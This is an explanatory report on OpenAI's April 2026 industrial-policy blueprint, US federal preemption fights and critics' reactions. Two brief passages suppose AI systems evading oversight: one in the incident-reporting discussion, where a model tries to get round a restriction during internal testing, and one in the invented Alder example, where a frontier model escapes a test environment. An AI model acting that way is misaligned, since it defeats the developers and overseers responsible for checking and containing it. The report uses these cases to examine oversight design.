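# Should AI executives shape their own regulation? The debate after Sam Altman's April 2026 blueprint

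## What happened in April 2026, and what was Congress considering?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States also work to shape the rules for those systems. They lobby lawmakers and officials, they or their executives put money into elections, and some publish policy proposals. In April 2026, one such proposal started a public argument about this practice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a 13-page paper on how government should tax and regulate advanced AI and share its gains, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it to the press. Congress had never passed a comprehensive AI law. It was considering whether to write one, and the main dispute was over whether such a law should override state AI laws.

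Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one, so in practice rules for frontier models apply to only a handful of firms.

### The week of the release

The paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*, came out on Monday 6 April. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter issue sent the same day, lists 20 proposals, ranging from a public wealth fund to audits of frontier models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026), the paper was at least OpenAI's second of its kind in two years, but the launch was different this time.

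That morning the news site Axios (2026) led its newsletter with a column by Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei, who had interviewed Altman for half an hour. Altman told them that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans, was close. They paraphrased him as saying that the country needed a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era reforms of the early 1900s or Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s. The comparison made headlines, although Altman does not use the words "New Deal" in the 22-minute video of the interview. Allen and VandeHei called the paper a "blueprint", as Altman did on camera. They treated it as corporate strategy as much as policy, and disclosed that OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement with Axios and helps fund some of Axios's local newsrooms.

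On camera, in Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, Altman was more modest than the column. When Allen introduced the paper as an ambitious new agenda, Altman replied that "agenda is too strong of a word". He said these were ideas, some good and some bad, and that it was not up to OpenAI to decide among them. Allen told Altman that nothing in the paper looked friendly to President Donald Trump, and that one Axios editor had likened it to a Bernie Sanders fever dream. Altman answered that OpenAI had discussed some of the ideas with Democrats and Republicans and found both more receptive than expected.

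Altman then ranked the ideas by how ready Washington was for them. He said that building more energy supply to hold down electricity prices had the most support, and that something on privacy looked likely too. How much auditing to require of frontier systems was harder, because nobody wanted to overregulate or to run a big risk. Changes to the tax system were near the limit of what politicians would discuss. OpenAI needs more energy supply for its own growth because it is a very large buyer of computing power, while the audits that would bind it ranked lower.

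At two that afternoon Altman discussed the ideas at the OpenAI Forum, the company's own events programme, with its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement on its website, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models, and promised a new meeting place in Washington from May. It also invited comments by email. By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and had stopped taking new ones.

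Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, judged that the blueprint was meant for policymakers rather than the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT each week. It came out on an awkward day for its sponsor, because the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman's trustworthiness the same Monday.

By Friday, debate had shifted from what the paper proposed to whether it was proper for Altman to publish it. On 10 April the news site Semafor ran a debate on AI executives' influence over regulation. Introducing it in *Debatable*, Chalfant (2026) described technology executives as fixtures on Capitol Hill. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were also moving into political spending, and Altman had gone a step further by publishing a blueprint. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises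 corporate influence on government, did not want the companies to write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI both thought that government could not write them without industry.

Leamer was an interested party. Build American AI is affiliated with Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest donors.

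### Whose document it was

Chalfant referred to Altman's proposals as "his suggestions", and the Axios column opened with Altman himself publishing the plan, but neither credits him with writing it. Goldman says OpenAI's global affairs team wrote it. OpenAI said in its newsletter that its policy and research teams developed the ideas together. A podcast description from The President's Tech Brief, whose guest was OpenAI's head of policy operations, Morgan Dwyer, also gives the researchers partial credit.

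These credits are broadly consistent. Global affairs is the policy side of OpenAI, and the company filed the announcement under that heading. The researchers' contribution is harder to judge because OpenAI has an obvious reason to emphasize it. Readers would see a paper by scientists who know what is coming differently from one by a government-relations department. It is safest to describe the April blueprint as a corporate document that Altman presented and stood behind. Altman told Allen much the same about decisions at OpenAI in general, describing himself as one voice inside the company, though "obviously a big one".

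Chris Lehane heads the OpenAI global affairs team that wrote the paper, and Goldman reports that people also consider him a force behind Leading the Future's efforts. If so, an executive whose team invited democratic debate was also involved in a campaign to influence who sits in Congress. That does not make the paper's ideas bad, but it means the debate is about a company with several ways of influencing politics, and only partly about what its chief executive believes.

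### Federal law in April 2026

Many US laws, such as consumer protection and fraud statutes, applied to AI, but there was no general federal regime for it, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint* noted that spring. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of AI bills compiled by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one as enacted by 4 May, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent.

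Testing of frontier models rested on goodwill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department, examines models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a notice of December 2025 from the standards institute that houses it, says that leading companies work with it voluntarily to evaluate their most capable models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made such agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in early May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No federal statute obliged any of them to do so. (The body has since changed its name. The federal government now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'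 means for the Pentagon*, reported, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new title.)

States had moved faster than Congress. California and New York had both passed safety and transparency laws for frontier models, and Colorado had a law against algorithmic discrimination. The companies responded by calling for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can either set a national standard and forbid states to depart from it, or forbid state rules and put little or nothing in their place.

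Congress's first serious attempt to block state AI regulation came in 2025, when House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators softened it into a condition on federal money but disagreed about how much money was at stake. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the text put $42 billion of broadband grants at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which presents Cantwell's side, reports that the opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

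On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

That tally overstates the hostility to preemption. The day before, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved the amendment, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists' voices. Blackburn then backed out, saying that states must stay free to act until Congress passed its own protections, including laws that would preempt the states' own. Democrats were united against the moratorium and the Republican majority was slim, so a handful of Republican defectors was enough to defeat it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Once defeat was clear, every senator but Tillis voted against the moratorium, including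 Cruz. The vote did show that senators would not take power from the states without offering something in exchange. A second attempt that year, to put preemption into the annual defence bill, also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

Trump then tried without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order worked through the federal agencies:

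- The Attorney General was to set up, within 30 days, a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list were to lose part of their remaining broadband money as far as federal law allowed.
- Other departments were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones.

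The order also required two of Trump's advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law that would preempt state AI rules. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data-centre infrastructure, or states' own use of AI.

The White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March 2026, seventeen days before the April blueprint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI, prepared the four-page document. *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), from Digital Health Insights, counts 27 recommendations in it. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers and control of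 their own purchasing, but they could no longer regulate AI development or penalise a developer when somebody else used its model to break the law.

The White House framework proposed nothing comparable to take the states' place. It recommended that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards". For frontier models, it called only for national security agencies to develop enough expertise to understand them, partly by consulting the companies that make them. The White House plan therefore already gave industry a large role in setting its own standards before OpenAI published its blueprint.

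Congress had a rival text, a discussion draft that Blackburn released on 18 March, two days before the White House framework. Both sought to protect children and creators, but Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* found Blackburn's draft much stricter on developers. Chatbot makers would owe users a legal duty of care, individuals would gain new rights to sue, and companies would have to report jobs lost to AI. The draft would preempt state law only narrowly, so states could still go further than the federal rule on child safety, for instance. Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* considered it the most concrete bill language so far and expected Cruz to offer a proposal too.

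A week after the April blueprint, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described a federal AI standard as unlikely to pass that year, with the Iran war, government funding and the November midterm elections all competing for Congress's time. It was a good moment for a company with views on AI law to speak, because the White House had supplied principles and lawmakers were still looking for bill text.

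### What the three companies sell, and why federal rules matter to them

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses and programmers to use its models in their own products. Any requirement to submit frontier models to audits or tests before release would apply directly to what OpenAI sells and could delay new releases. OpenAI and Google had already expressed support for moving AI regulation from the states to Congress, Insurance Journal reported at the time of the moratorium vote. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, wrote that the paper came as competition was rising and a stock-market listing was approaching, and investors in a listing care a good deal about which laws will apply.

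Meta's position is different because it makes its money mainly from advertising, not from selling AI. It builds AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to keep people using them and to target ads. These products reach users in every state, many of them minors, so complying with fifty sets of rules on chatbots and children is a direct cost. The 2025 moratorium was the top priority for Meta, Microsoft and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Meta has also released models that anyone can download and alter. Developers that do this cannot withdraw the copies, so they have an unusually strong interest in the White House's proposal on liability for other people's misuse.

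Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, chiefly to businesses and software developers. Like OpenAI, it depends on its frontier models, so any federal testing rule would affect it immediately. The government is also a customer, and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* cites Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. For Anthropic, limits on government use of AI are therefore a commercial issue as well as a civil-liberties one, because they affect the terms on which it can sell.

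## What does the blueprint propose, and whom would it bind?

In the April blueprint, OpenAI asks far more of governments than of AI companies. OpenAI's newsletter divides the 20 ideas into eleven for an "open economy" that spreads the gains from AI and nine for a "resilient society" that can cope with its dangers. Most of the 20 are jobs for Congress, federal agencies or employers. A handful would regulate companies like OpenAI. The word "require" appears only once in the list, in a line about audits that might become necessary.

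OpenAI called the ideas early and exploratory, so nobody should expect finished bill text. But a company can support "audits" or "incident reporting" at little risk until someone specifies who must act, when the duty starts, who pays, who checks, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

### Audits, incident reports and containment

OpenAI's audit proposal comes closest to a binding rule for AI companies. Policymakers would develop audit standards and help a network of auditors to form. They would also prepare for a future in which "a narrow set of highly capable models" that pose national security risks need audits before and after release. According to Salvaggio's account of the full text, OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI and audit standards developed in coordination with national security agencies.

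A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's models or safety practices, can go further than the voluntary pre-deployment evaluations that CAISI already runs. It can also cover how the company guards a model against theft and who inside the company may approve a release. Auditing again after release makes sense because companies keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them.

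OpenAI's summary doesn't specify whether a failed audit would stop a release, which is the detail that matters most to a developer. If auditors can only publish their findings, a company may decide to accept the bad press. If a regulator can block the release, the audit is effectively a licence. Who hires the auditor also matters, since a firm that depends on its client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

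The threshold would exempt most developers from the stricter rules. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, quotes the blueprint as proposing "stronger controls" for some models while preserving "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems". Nemitz, a former European Commission official, finds that dividing line convenient for OpenAI. On its face, though, it places the burden on OpenAI and its closest rivals, and smaller competitors would face the stronger controls only if they reached the frontier.

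Incident reporting could apply to more companies, which would share information about AI failures, misuse and near misses with the authorities. Ecoffet, who worked on the paper, told the OpenAI Forum that the idea was modeled on aviation, where even minor incidents go into a database so that other companies can learn about the risk and possible fixes (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026).

US aviation has two kinds of reporting. Airlines must notify federal investigators of crashes and serious incidents. Pilots and crew may also report lesser mishaps confidentially to a NASA-run database, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it promptly. People report more under the confidential system because they risk little by being honest, but compulsory reporting is useful for reaching operators who would rather keep quiet. OpenAI's proposed system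 for companies to "share information" sounds closer to the confidential kind.

An AI version would also need a definition of a near miss. Radar records when two planes pass too close, but when a model tries to get round a restriction during an internal test, the only record may be in the developer's own logs. The authorities then depend on the company to notice the incident and tell them.

Containment playbooks are response plans for dangerous systems already in use. How much a plan can achieve depends on how the model was released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, and the plan mainly has to settle who may order that. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files that hold what it learned in training, it can no longer cut off access. Containment then means warning likely targets, repairing the software that the model can attack and getting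 hosting companies to take copies down.

Altman argued at the OpenAI Forum that the world needs such defences whatever OpenAI does. Even if the leading companies could prevent all misuse of their own models, he said, open-source models would soon be good at writing code, and therefore at finding security holes. He proposed giving strong models to trusted defenders first and addressing weak points, such as a power plant whose software nobody has understood for 20 years. He added that OpenAI was still responsible for building safe systems.

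I would not dispute the reasoning, but it changes who has to act.

 

Salvaggio reads the paper as leaving testing before release to companies and nearly everything after release to the public. OpenAI also did not treat these ideas as urgent. Its June 2026 public policy agenda still lists containment playbooks, incident reporting and international bodies as "more ambitious ideas" for policymakers to begin considering. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, is more specific and gives CAISI the leading role in frontier safety.

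### Company charters, public input and government's own use of AI

OpenAI wants to "encourage" frontier AI companies to adopt mission-aligned governance, and gives the public benefit corporation as an example. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which directors must balance against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where many large US companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who neglect that balance, so members of the public cannot. OpenAI's business already has this form, as Salvaggio points out. Anthropic has it too, but Meta does not. The proposal would therefore require little change at OpenAI, even if Congress made it mandatory.

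OpenAI proposes "structured, representative processes" for public input on alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, so that engineers and executives don't decide alone whose intentions count. For instance, a panel of citizens drawn by lot could deliberate on how a chatbot should handle political questions. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify who would convene such a panel or whether a company would have to follow its advice. Altman told the OpenAI Forum that public debate is not enough unless companies listen and feed the results back into the system. Salvaggio counters that OpenAI could start tomorrow without a law, an objection that is hard to answer.

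Limits on government use would bind public agencies instead of companies. A legal limit might forbid an agency to use AI for some kinds of surveillance, and a technical one might block a prohibited request or log it for an overseer. These limits would still affect AI companies, because a supplier that objects to a certain use could cite the statute instead of fighting over its contract, as Anthropic had to do with the Pentagon.

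The other three safety ideas are mostly public programmes. One would develop tools and markets for detecting and preventing misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Another, the "AI trust stack", would let people verify what an AI system produced or did while preserving privacy, and could lead to a labelling requirement for developers. The third is an international network of AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises.

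### The wealth fund, taxes, access and energy

Seven of the eleven economic ideas mainly concern workers, new businesses and public services. Workers would get a formal say in how employers use AI, and they would keep benefits such as health insurance when they change jobs. They would also share in productivity gains through better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Nemitz notes that on hours the paper proposes only incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week for a limited time. Other ideas would help workers start AI-powered businesses, expand jobs in care and education, and build AI-enabled research laboratories.

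The seventh is a safety net that expands automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. One of Altman's colleagues stressed at the OpenAI Forum that many of the economic measures should depend on such disruption, because they would be disruptive in today's economy. Government would need a way to tell job losses caused by AI from ordinary layoffs, which is difficult when a company cuts staff for several reasons.

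The remaining four ideas affect what AI companies earn and spend.

The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a financial stake in AI. The Next Web (2026) describes a national fund, started partly with money from AI companies, that would invest in AI firms and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. It compares the fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. But Alaska could charge for the oil because it owned the land, and the federal government has no similar claim on the income of AI companies unless Congress creates one.

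If the fund held $100 billion and paid out 5% a year, each of roughly 340 million people would receive about $15 a year. Paying each person $1,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $6.8 trillion. A voluntary gift from a few companies could start a fund, but it could not replace many lost wages.

As Nemitz quotes it, the paper proposes that policymakers and AI companies "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund", so the companies would help decide how much they contribute. In June, American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, cited reports that OpenAI might donate equity to the government, and noted that Congress would first have to establish a fund. In a July article on Senator Bernie Sanders's rival plan, Fortune (2026) asked who would choose the investments and what would happen if the AI companies' shares fell. A government that owns such shares also has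 a reason to regulate the companies less strictly, since a strict audit that delays a product could reduce the public's dividend.

On taxes, the paper's verb is "could". Policymakers "could rebalance the tax base", as Fortune (2026) quotes it, towards capital gains at the top, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns". The reason is that payroll taxes shrink if AI replaces paid work. Each tax would reach different people:

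- A higher tax on capital gains falls on founders and investors when they sell their shares.
- A higher corporate income tax falls on profits in every industry, and a fast-growing AI company that spends more than it earns may owe little.
- A tax on AI-driven returns would be aimed more directly at companies like OpenAI, but somebody would have to separate those returns from the rest of a company's income.
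- A tax on automated labour, which the paper also floats, might fall on the business that replaces its staff and spare the developer that sold it the model.

Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that AI-generated value is hard to measure where people and machines work together, which would make taxes on it hard to enforce. Altman told the OpenAI Forum that government would probably have to explore taxing AI's work instead of human income, but added that no change might be needed.

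The "Right to AI" would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities among those who should have affordable access. Lehane had argued for the right in August 2025, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, and said it meant a baseline for everyone, not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". A right usually implies that somebody has a duty to provide it, but OpenAI has not settled who. Government could subsidise the baseline, which would send public money to the companies that sell AI, or a law could oblige those companies to offer it free and bear the cost.

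Grid expansion would help OpenAI most directly. According to SiliconANGLE, the paper proposes financial incentives for utilities and easier access to components such as advanced conductors, which carry more power than ordinary lines. It also proposes that data centres "pay their own way" so that households don't subsidise them, Nemitz reports. These aims can conflict when a new line serves both a data centre and a town, because a regulator has to divide the cost and any public subsidy for the line partly subsidises the data centre. Altman justifies the building by arguing that if computing power stays scarce, the richest people and companies will bid up its price and shut others out.

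### Who would have to do what

In the table, "open" means that neither OpenAI's summary nor the passages that journalists and critics quote from the paper settle the point.

| Idea | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Who pays | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Developers of a "narrow set" of models | A highly capable model that poses national security risks; exact threshold open | Open | CAISI and security agencies have a role in standards; enforcer and penalty open |
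| Incident reporting | AI companies | A failure, misuse or near miss; definitions open | Open | Reports go to unnamed "authorities"; penalty open |
| Containment playbooks | Policymakers; developers' part open | A dangerous or uncontrolled system; who declares it so is open | Open | Open |
| Mission-aligned governance | Frontier AI companies | None, only encouragement | Open | Open |
| Limits on government use | Government agencies | An agency's use of AI; which uses is open | Open | More oversight, but by whom is open; penalty open |
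| Public input | Open | Design and alignment of AI systems | Open | Open |
| Public Wealth Fund | Congress; AI companies as contributors | Open | AI companies in part; amounts open | Open |
| Taxes on capital and AI-driven gains | Congress, then the taxpayers it names | Capital gains, profits or AI-driven returns; rates open | Investors and companies | Existing tax authorities for existing taxes; open for new ones |
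| Right to AI | Policymakers; companies' part open | Open | Open; public subsidy possible | Open |
| Grid expansion | Government, utilities and data-centre owners | Demand for power from AI | Public incentives and data centres; the split is open | Open |

Only the taxes already have a means of enforcement, because the Internal Revenue Service collects tax on profits and capital gains and penalises people who don't pay. Altman told Axios that these measures were also near the limit of what politicians would discuss. Congress would still have to choose an enforcer and a penalty for the safety ideas.

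### Two hypothetical companies

Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Alder has a frontier model that millions of people use and that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software. Birch is a start-up with 20 employees and a small model that drafts letters for insurance companies.

Alder's model plausibly poses a national security risk, so Alder would need an audit before releasing it and another afterwards. Birch would need neither. Suppose Birch then retrains its model to write code, and it turns out to be nearly as good as Alder's at breaking into systems. Birch would still be exempt under a threshold based on computing power or company size, but not under one based on what a model can do. OpenAI's wording suggests a capability threshold, which is better for safety but would put Birch's 20 employees through an audit designed for a company like Alder.

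Alder and Birch might both have to report incidents from the start, because OpenAI's summary refers to "companies" without limiting their size. Alder would report that its model had escaped a test environment. Birch might have to report a customer who used its letter-writing model to file thousands of false claims. If Birch had published the model's weights, it could no longer withdraw the copies, so a containment playbook would be more useful against the fraud than any order to Birch. Only Alder would be encouraged to become a public benefit corporation, because that proposal applies to frontier companies.

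The financial proposals would affect Alder and Birch differently. Alder might contribute shares to the Public Wealth Fund, while Birch and the insurers that buy its model could receive investment from it. Alder's early investors would pay more tax when they sold their shares. Birch would owe no tax on profits while it was making a loss, but an insurer that had replaced its clerks with Birch's model might owe a tax on automated labour. A subsidised Right to AI could bring Alder new customers, possibly including some of Birch's. Alder would pay for its data centres' power, and Birch, which rents its computing, would pay part of such costs through its rent.

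Alder therefore has most of the new duties. Because OpenAI resembles Alder, this is some evidence of OpenAI's good faith. But Alder can also afford to hire lawyers and take part in the discussions where officials set the threshold and the size of Alder's contribution.

### What the paper leaves out

Nemitz says the paper does not mention antitrust enforcement, data privacy protections or the power AI companies are accumulating. The antitrust omission is the most telling, because OpenAI proposes to share a concentrated industry's profits through taxes and a fund, and antitrust law is the usual way to question whether the industry should be so concentrated. Nemitz adds that the paper claims to oppose regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests.

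The trust stack is supposed to preserve privacy, but that is a design goal for one tool and does not limit what a company may collect from its users or do with their conversations. The blueprint's omission of such limits is odd, given that Altman told Axios the same day that some measure on privacy looked likely to pass.

Nemitz faults the paper for not requiring companies to disclose how much electricity and water their data centres use, and for not requiring independent checks of their sustainability claims. Without those figures, the public cannot tell whether data centres pay their own way.

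None of the 20 one-line summaries mentions copyright, legal liability for harm that a model causes, or federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption was the main AI dispute in Congress that month, and liability rules determine who pays when an audit misses a problem. A developer could support every idea on the list without taking a public position on either issue.

The blueprint calls for "new institutions, technical safeguards, and governance frameworks", in a passage quoted at the start of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*. At the OpenAI Forum, Achiam suggested that bodies somewhere between companies and governments could run these, arguing that companies have too little oversight and governments move slowly. He called this "spitballing" and did not think the blueprint quite covered it.

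### Grants and feedback

OpenAI presented the paper as the start of a discussion and offered to fund some of it through a pilot programme of fellowships, research grants and model credits. All of this support was for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", according to its announcement. That wording does not exclude critics, but a study of how to design the Public Wealth Fund would fit it more obviously than one arguing that the fund is a mistake. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value and keep researchers working with its products.

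OpenAI announced on 9 June that it had stopped taking comments, while it was still reviewing potential grant recipients. In the notice, it did not summarize the more than 400 responses or say how it would use them. A federal agency that proposes a rule normally has to consider public comments and answer the significant ones, but OpenAI, as a private company, had no such obligation. Outsiders could not tell from the notice whether the responses had changed any of the 20 ideas.

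## How did readers judge the blueprint when it came out?

Many reviewers of the April blueprint liked some of its ideas but doubted that OpenAI would work to enact them. Free-market writers believed OpenAI was sincere but disliked much of what it asked for.

### What readers liked

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. He told Goldman that the paper was "a real improvement" on earlier documents, which he found "even more floaty and high-level". He singled out audits, incident reporting and government restrictions on some uses of AI as good ideas. Calvin had no reason to flatter OpenAI, which he had accused of intimidating its critics, including Encode.

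Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to head AI policy at a United Nations office, thought OpenAI was right that governments are behind. She said most of them still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural change in the economy. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser on AI, agreed that institutions and safety nets were lagging and gave OpenAI credit for "putting this on paper".

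Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, was more generous. He expected any Big Tech proposal to serve its author, but wanted readers to take this one seriously because policymakers had produced nothing as comprehensive. He thought the wealth fund mattered most because he expected the owners of the machines to collect most of the income as machines replace labour. He also recalled a formula Altman has proposed elsewhere for such a fund, under which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. OpenAI left this formula out of the blueprint.

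On the day of the release, the blog Data Leverage called the range of ideas "quite exciting" and argued that they could reinforce one another. For example, workers who try out a new AI system produce data on how well it performs. Developers need that data, so it could give workers some bargaining power if they also had a say in how employers use AI. An article in Fortune (2026) the next day described the paper as "less like corporate positioning and more like an alarm bell". The article drew on an interview with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030.

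### Was any of it new?

Feliz's main complaint was that she had heard the blueprint's ideas before. The Senate held nine forums on AI policy while she worked there in 2023–24, and, in her words, "all of this was already said, all of it". She is mostly right. Nemitz notes that labour advocates have wanted portable benefits for decades, and Salvaggio points out that a 2024 California bill already included audits and incident reports.

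The paper includes warnings that companies rarely put in writing about themselves. OpenAI says that the gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", and that workers may become more productive without feeling any benefit.

Feliz's other point is more damaging, since an old idea can still be good. She saw a gap between naming solutions and "building real mechanisms to achieve them", and the blueprint has that gap almost everywhere.

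### Self-interest, marketing and cover

Velasco called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". The blueprint partly supports this view. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up three of its ideas as variations on "give us money": finance for AI-based start-ups, subsidised access to AI, and a bigger power grid. But OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains, which would cost the company or its investors money. It adds that regulation should not "entrench incumbents through regulatory capture", though a company can say this without giving anything up.

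Velasco wanted to make sure that the conversation did not end with OpenAI, which had started it, but she did not want people to dismiss the paper. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, for "testing, challenging, and building on" the paper's ideas. In April the company had offered money only for work that "builds on" them. The August wording is better, but OpenAI ran the inbox for comments and chose the grant winners itself.

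Salvaggio called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. His best example is the passage on helping workers start companies by letting AI do the accounting and procurement, in which he finds no stated role for government. Jack Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, for the libertarian magazine Reason, liked the same passage and pointed to its "startup-in-a-box" of model contracts and shared back-office services. A government could fund that, so the passage does contain a policy, but the policy would also create customers for OpenAI. Salvaggio's label suits the ideas on start-ups, access and energy, but not the tax ideas, because calling for a higher corporate tax does not help OpenAI sell chatbot subscriptions.

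Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the harshest charge, writing on X that the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes this large are politically very difficult and will not simply emerge as an alternative to ordinary regulation. A company that talks about them while resisting modest rules may end up with no rules at all. Kevin Callinan, in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, an opinion piece for the Irish union Fórsa, made a similar point about timing: "the harder the ask, the longer the delay".

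The blueprint only partly fits this description, because it makes small requests as well as huge ones. Congress could require incident reports without changing the tax code, and nothing in OpenAI's list requires audits to wait for a wealth fund. Whether the big ideas serve as cover depends on what OpenAI does with its money and its lobbyists, which readers can't learn from the paper.

Calvin's view ended up close to Leicht's. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the paper "a cynical comms document" that did not represent OpenAI's actual influence on politics, and asked the company to "take costly actions to prove me wrong". His praise was for the proposals, and he distrusted the company behind them. He had told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who push the same policies, a reference to Leading the Future's campaign against a New York candidate.

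Adrien Ecoffet, the OpenAI researcher who had worked on the paper, replied that scepticism was "totally reasonable" and accepted that "at this stage these are just words". He said he had led a group of researchers who suggested many of the proposals. Leicht thought the industry could do better by putting its political funding and lobbying skill behind such an agenda. Mowshowitz similarly said he would believe OpenAI once it used enough political capital to risk antagonising people such as David Sacks or the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. Kevin Frazier of that institute criticised the paper's safety-net ideas in Nicastro's article two days after the release, but by then OpenAI had done no more than publish them.

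### The New Deal comparison

OpenAI credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal with modernising the social contract, and says that superintelligence needs "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy". Nemitz replies that the New Deal bound companies by law, whereas OpenAI's ideas are "largely market-friendly and non-binding".

He is right about working hours. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made employers pay extra for work beyond a weekly limit, which soon became 40 hours. OpenAI proposes incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week. He is also right that OpenAI describes funding the wealth fund as a collaboration.

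But Nemitz overstates his case on taxes. OpenAI says only that policymakers could raise them, but if Congress did, nobody could opt out. A larger safety net would also be set by law. Salvaggio complains that OpenAI wants governments "to compel the industry" to take public input, so he and Nemitz cannot both be right about the whole paper.

The blueprint differs most clearly from the New Deal on workers' power. Callinan notes that the word "union" appears once in the blueprint's 13 pages, in the line about the 32-hour trials, and says that collective bargaining is "barely a footnote". OpenAI would give workers a formal say in how employers use AI, but an employer that only has to consult workers can still go ahead over their objections. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 went further by requiring employers to bargain with the union their workers had chosen.

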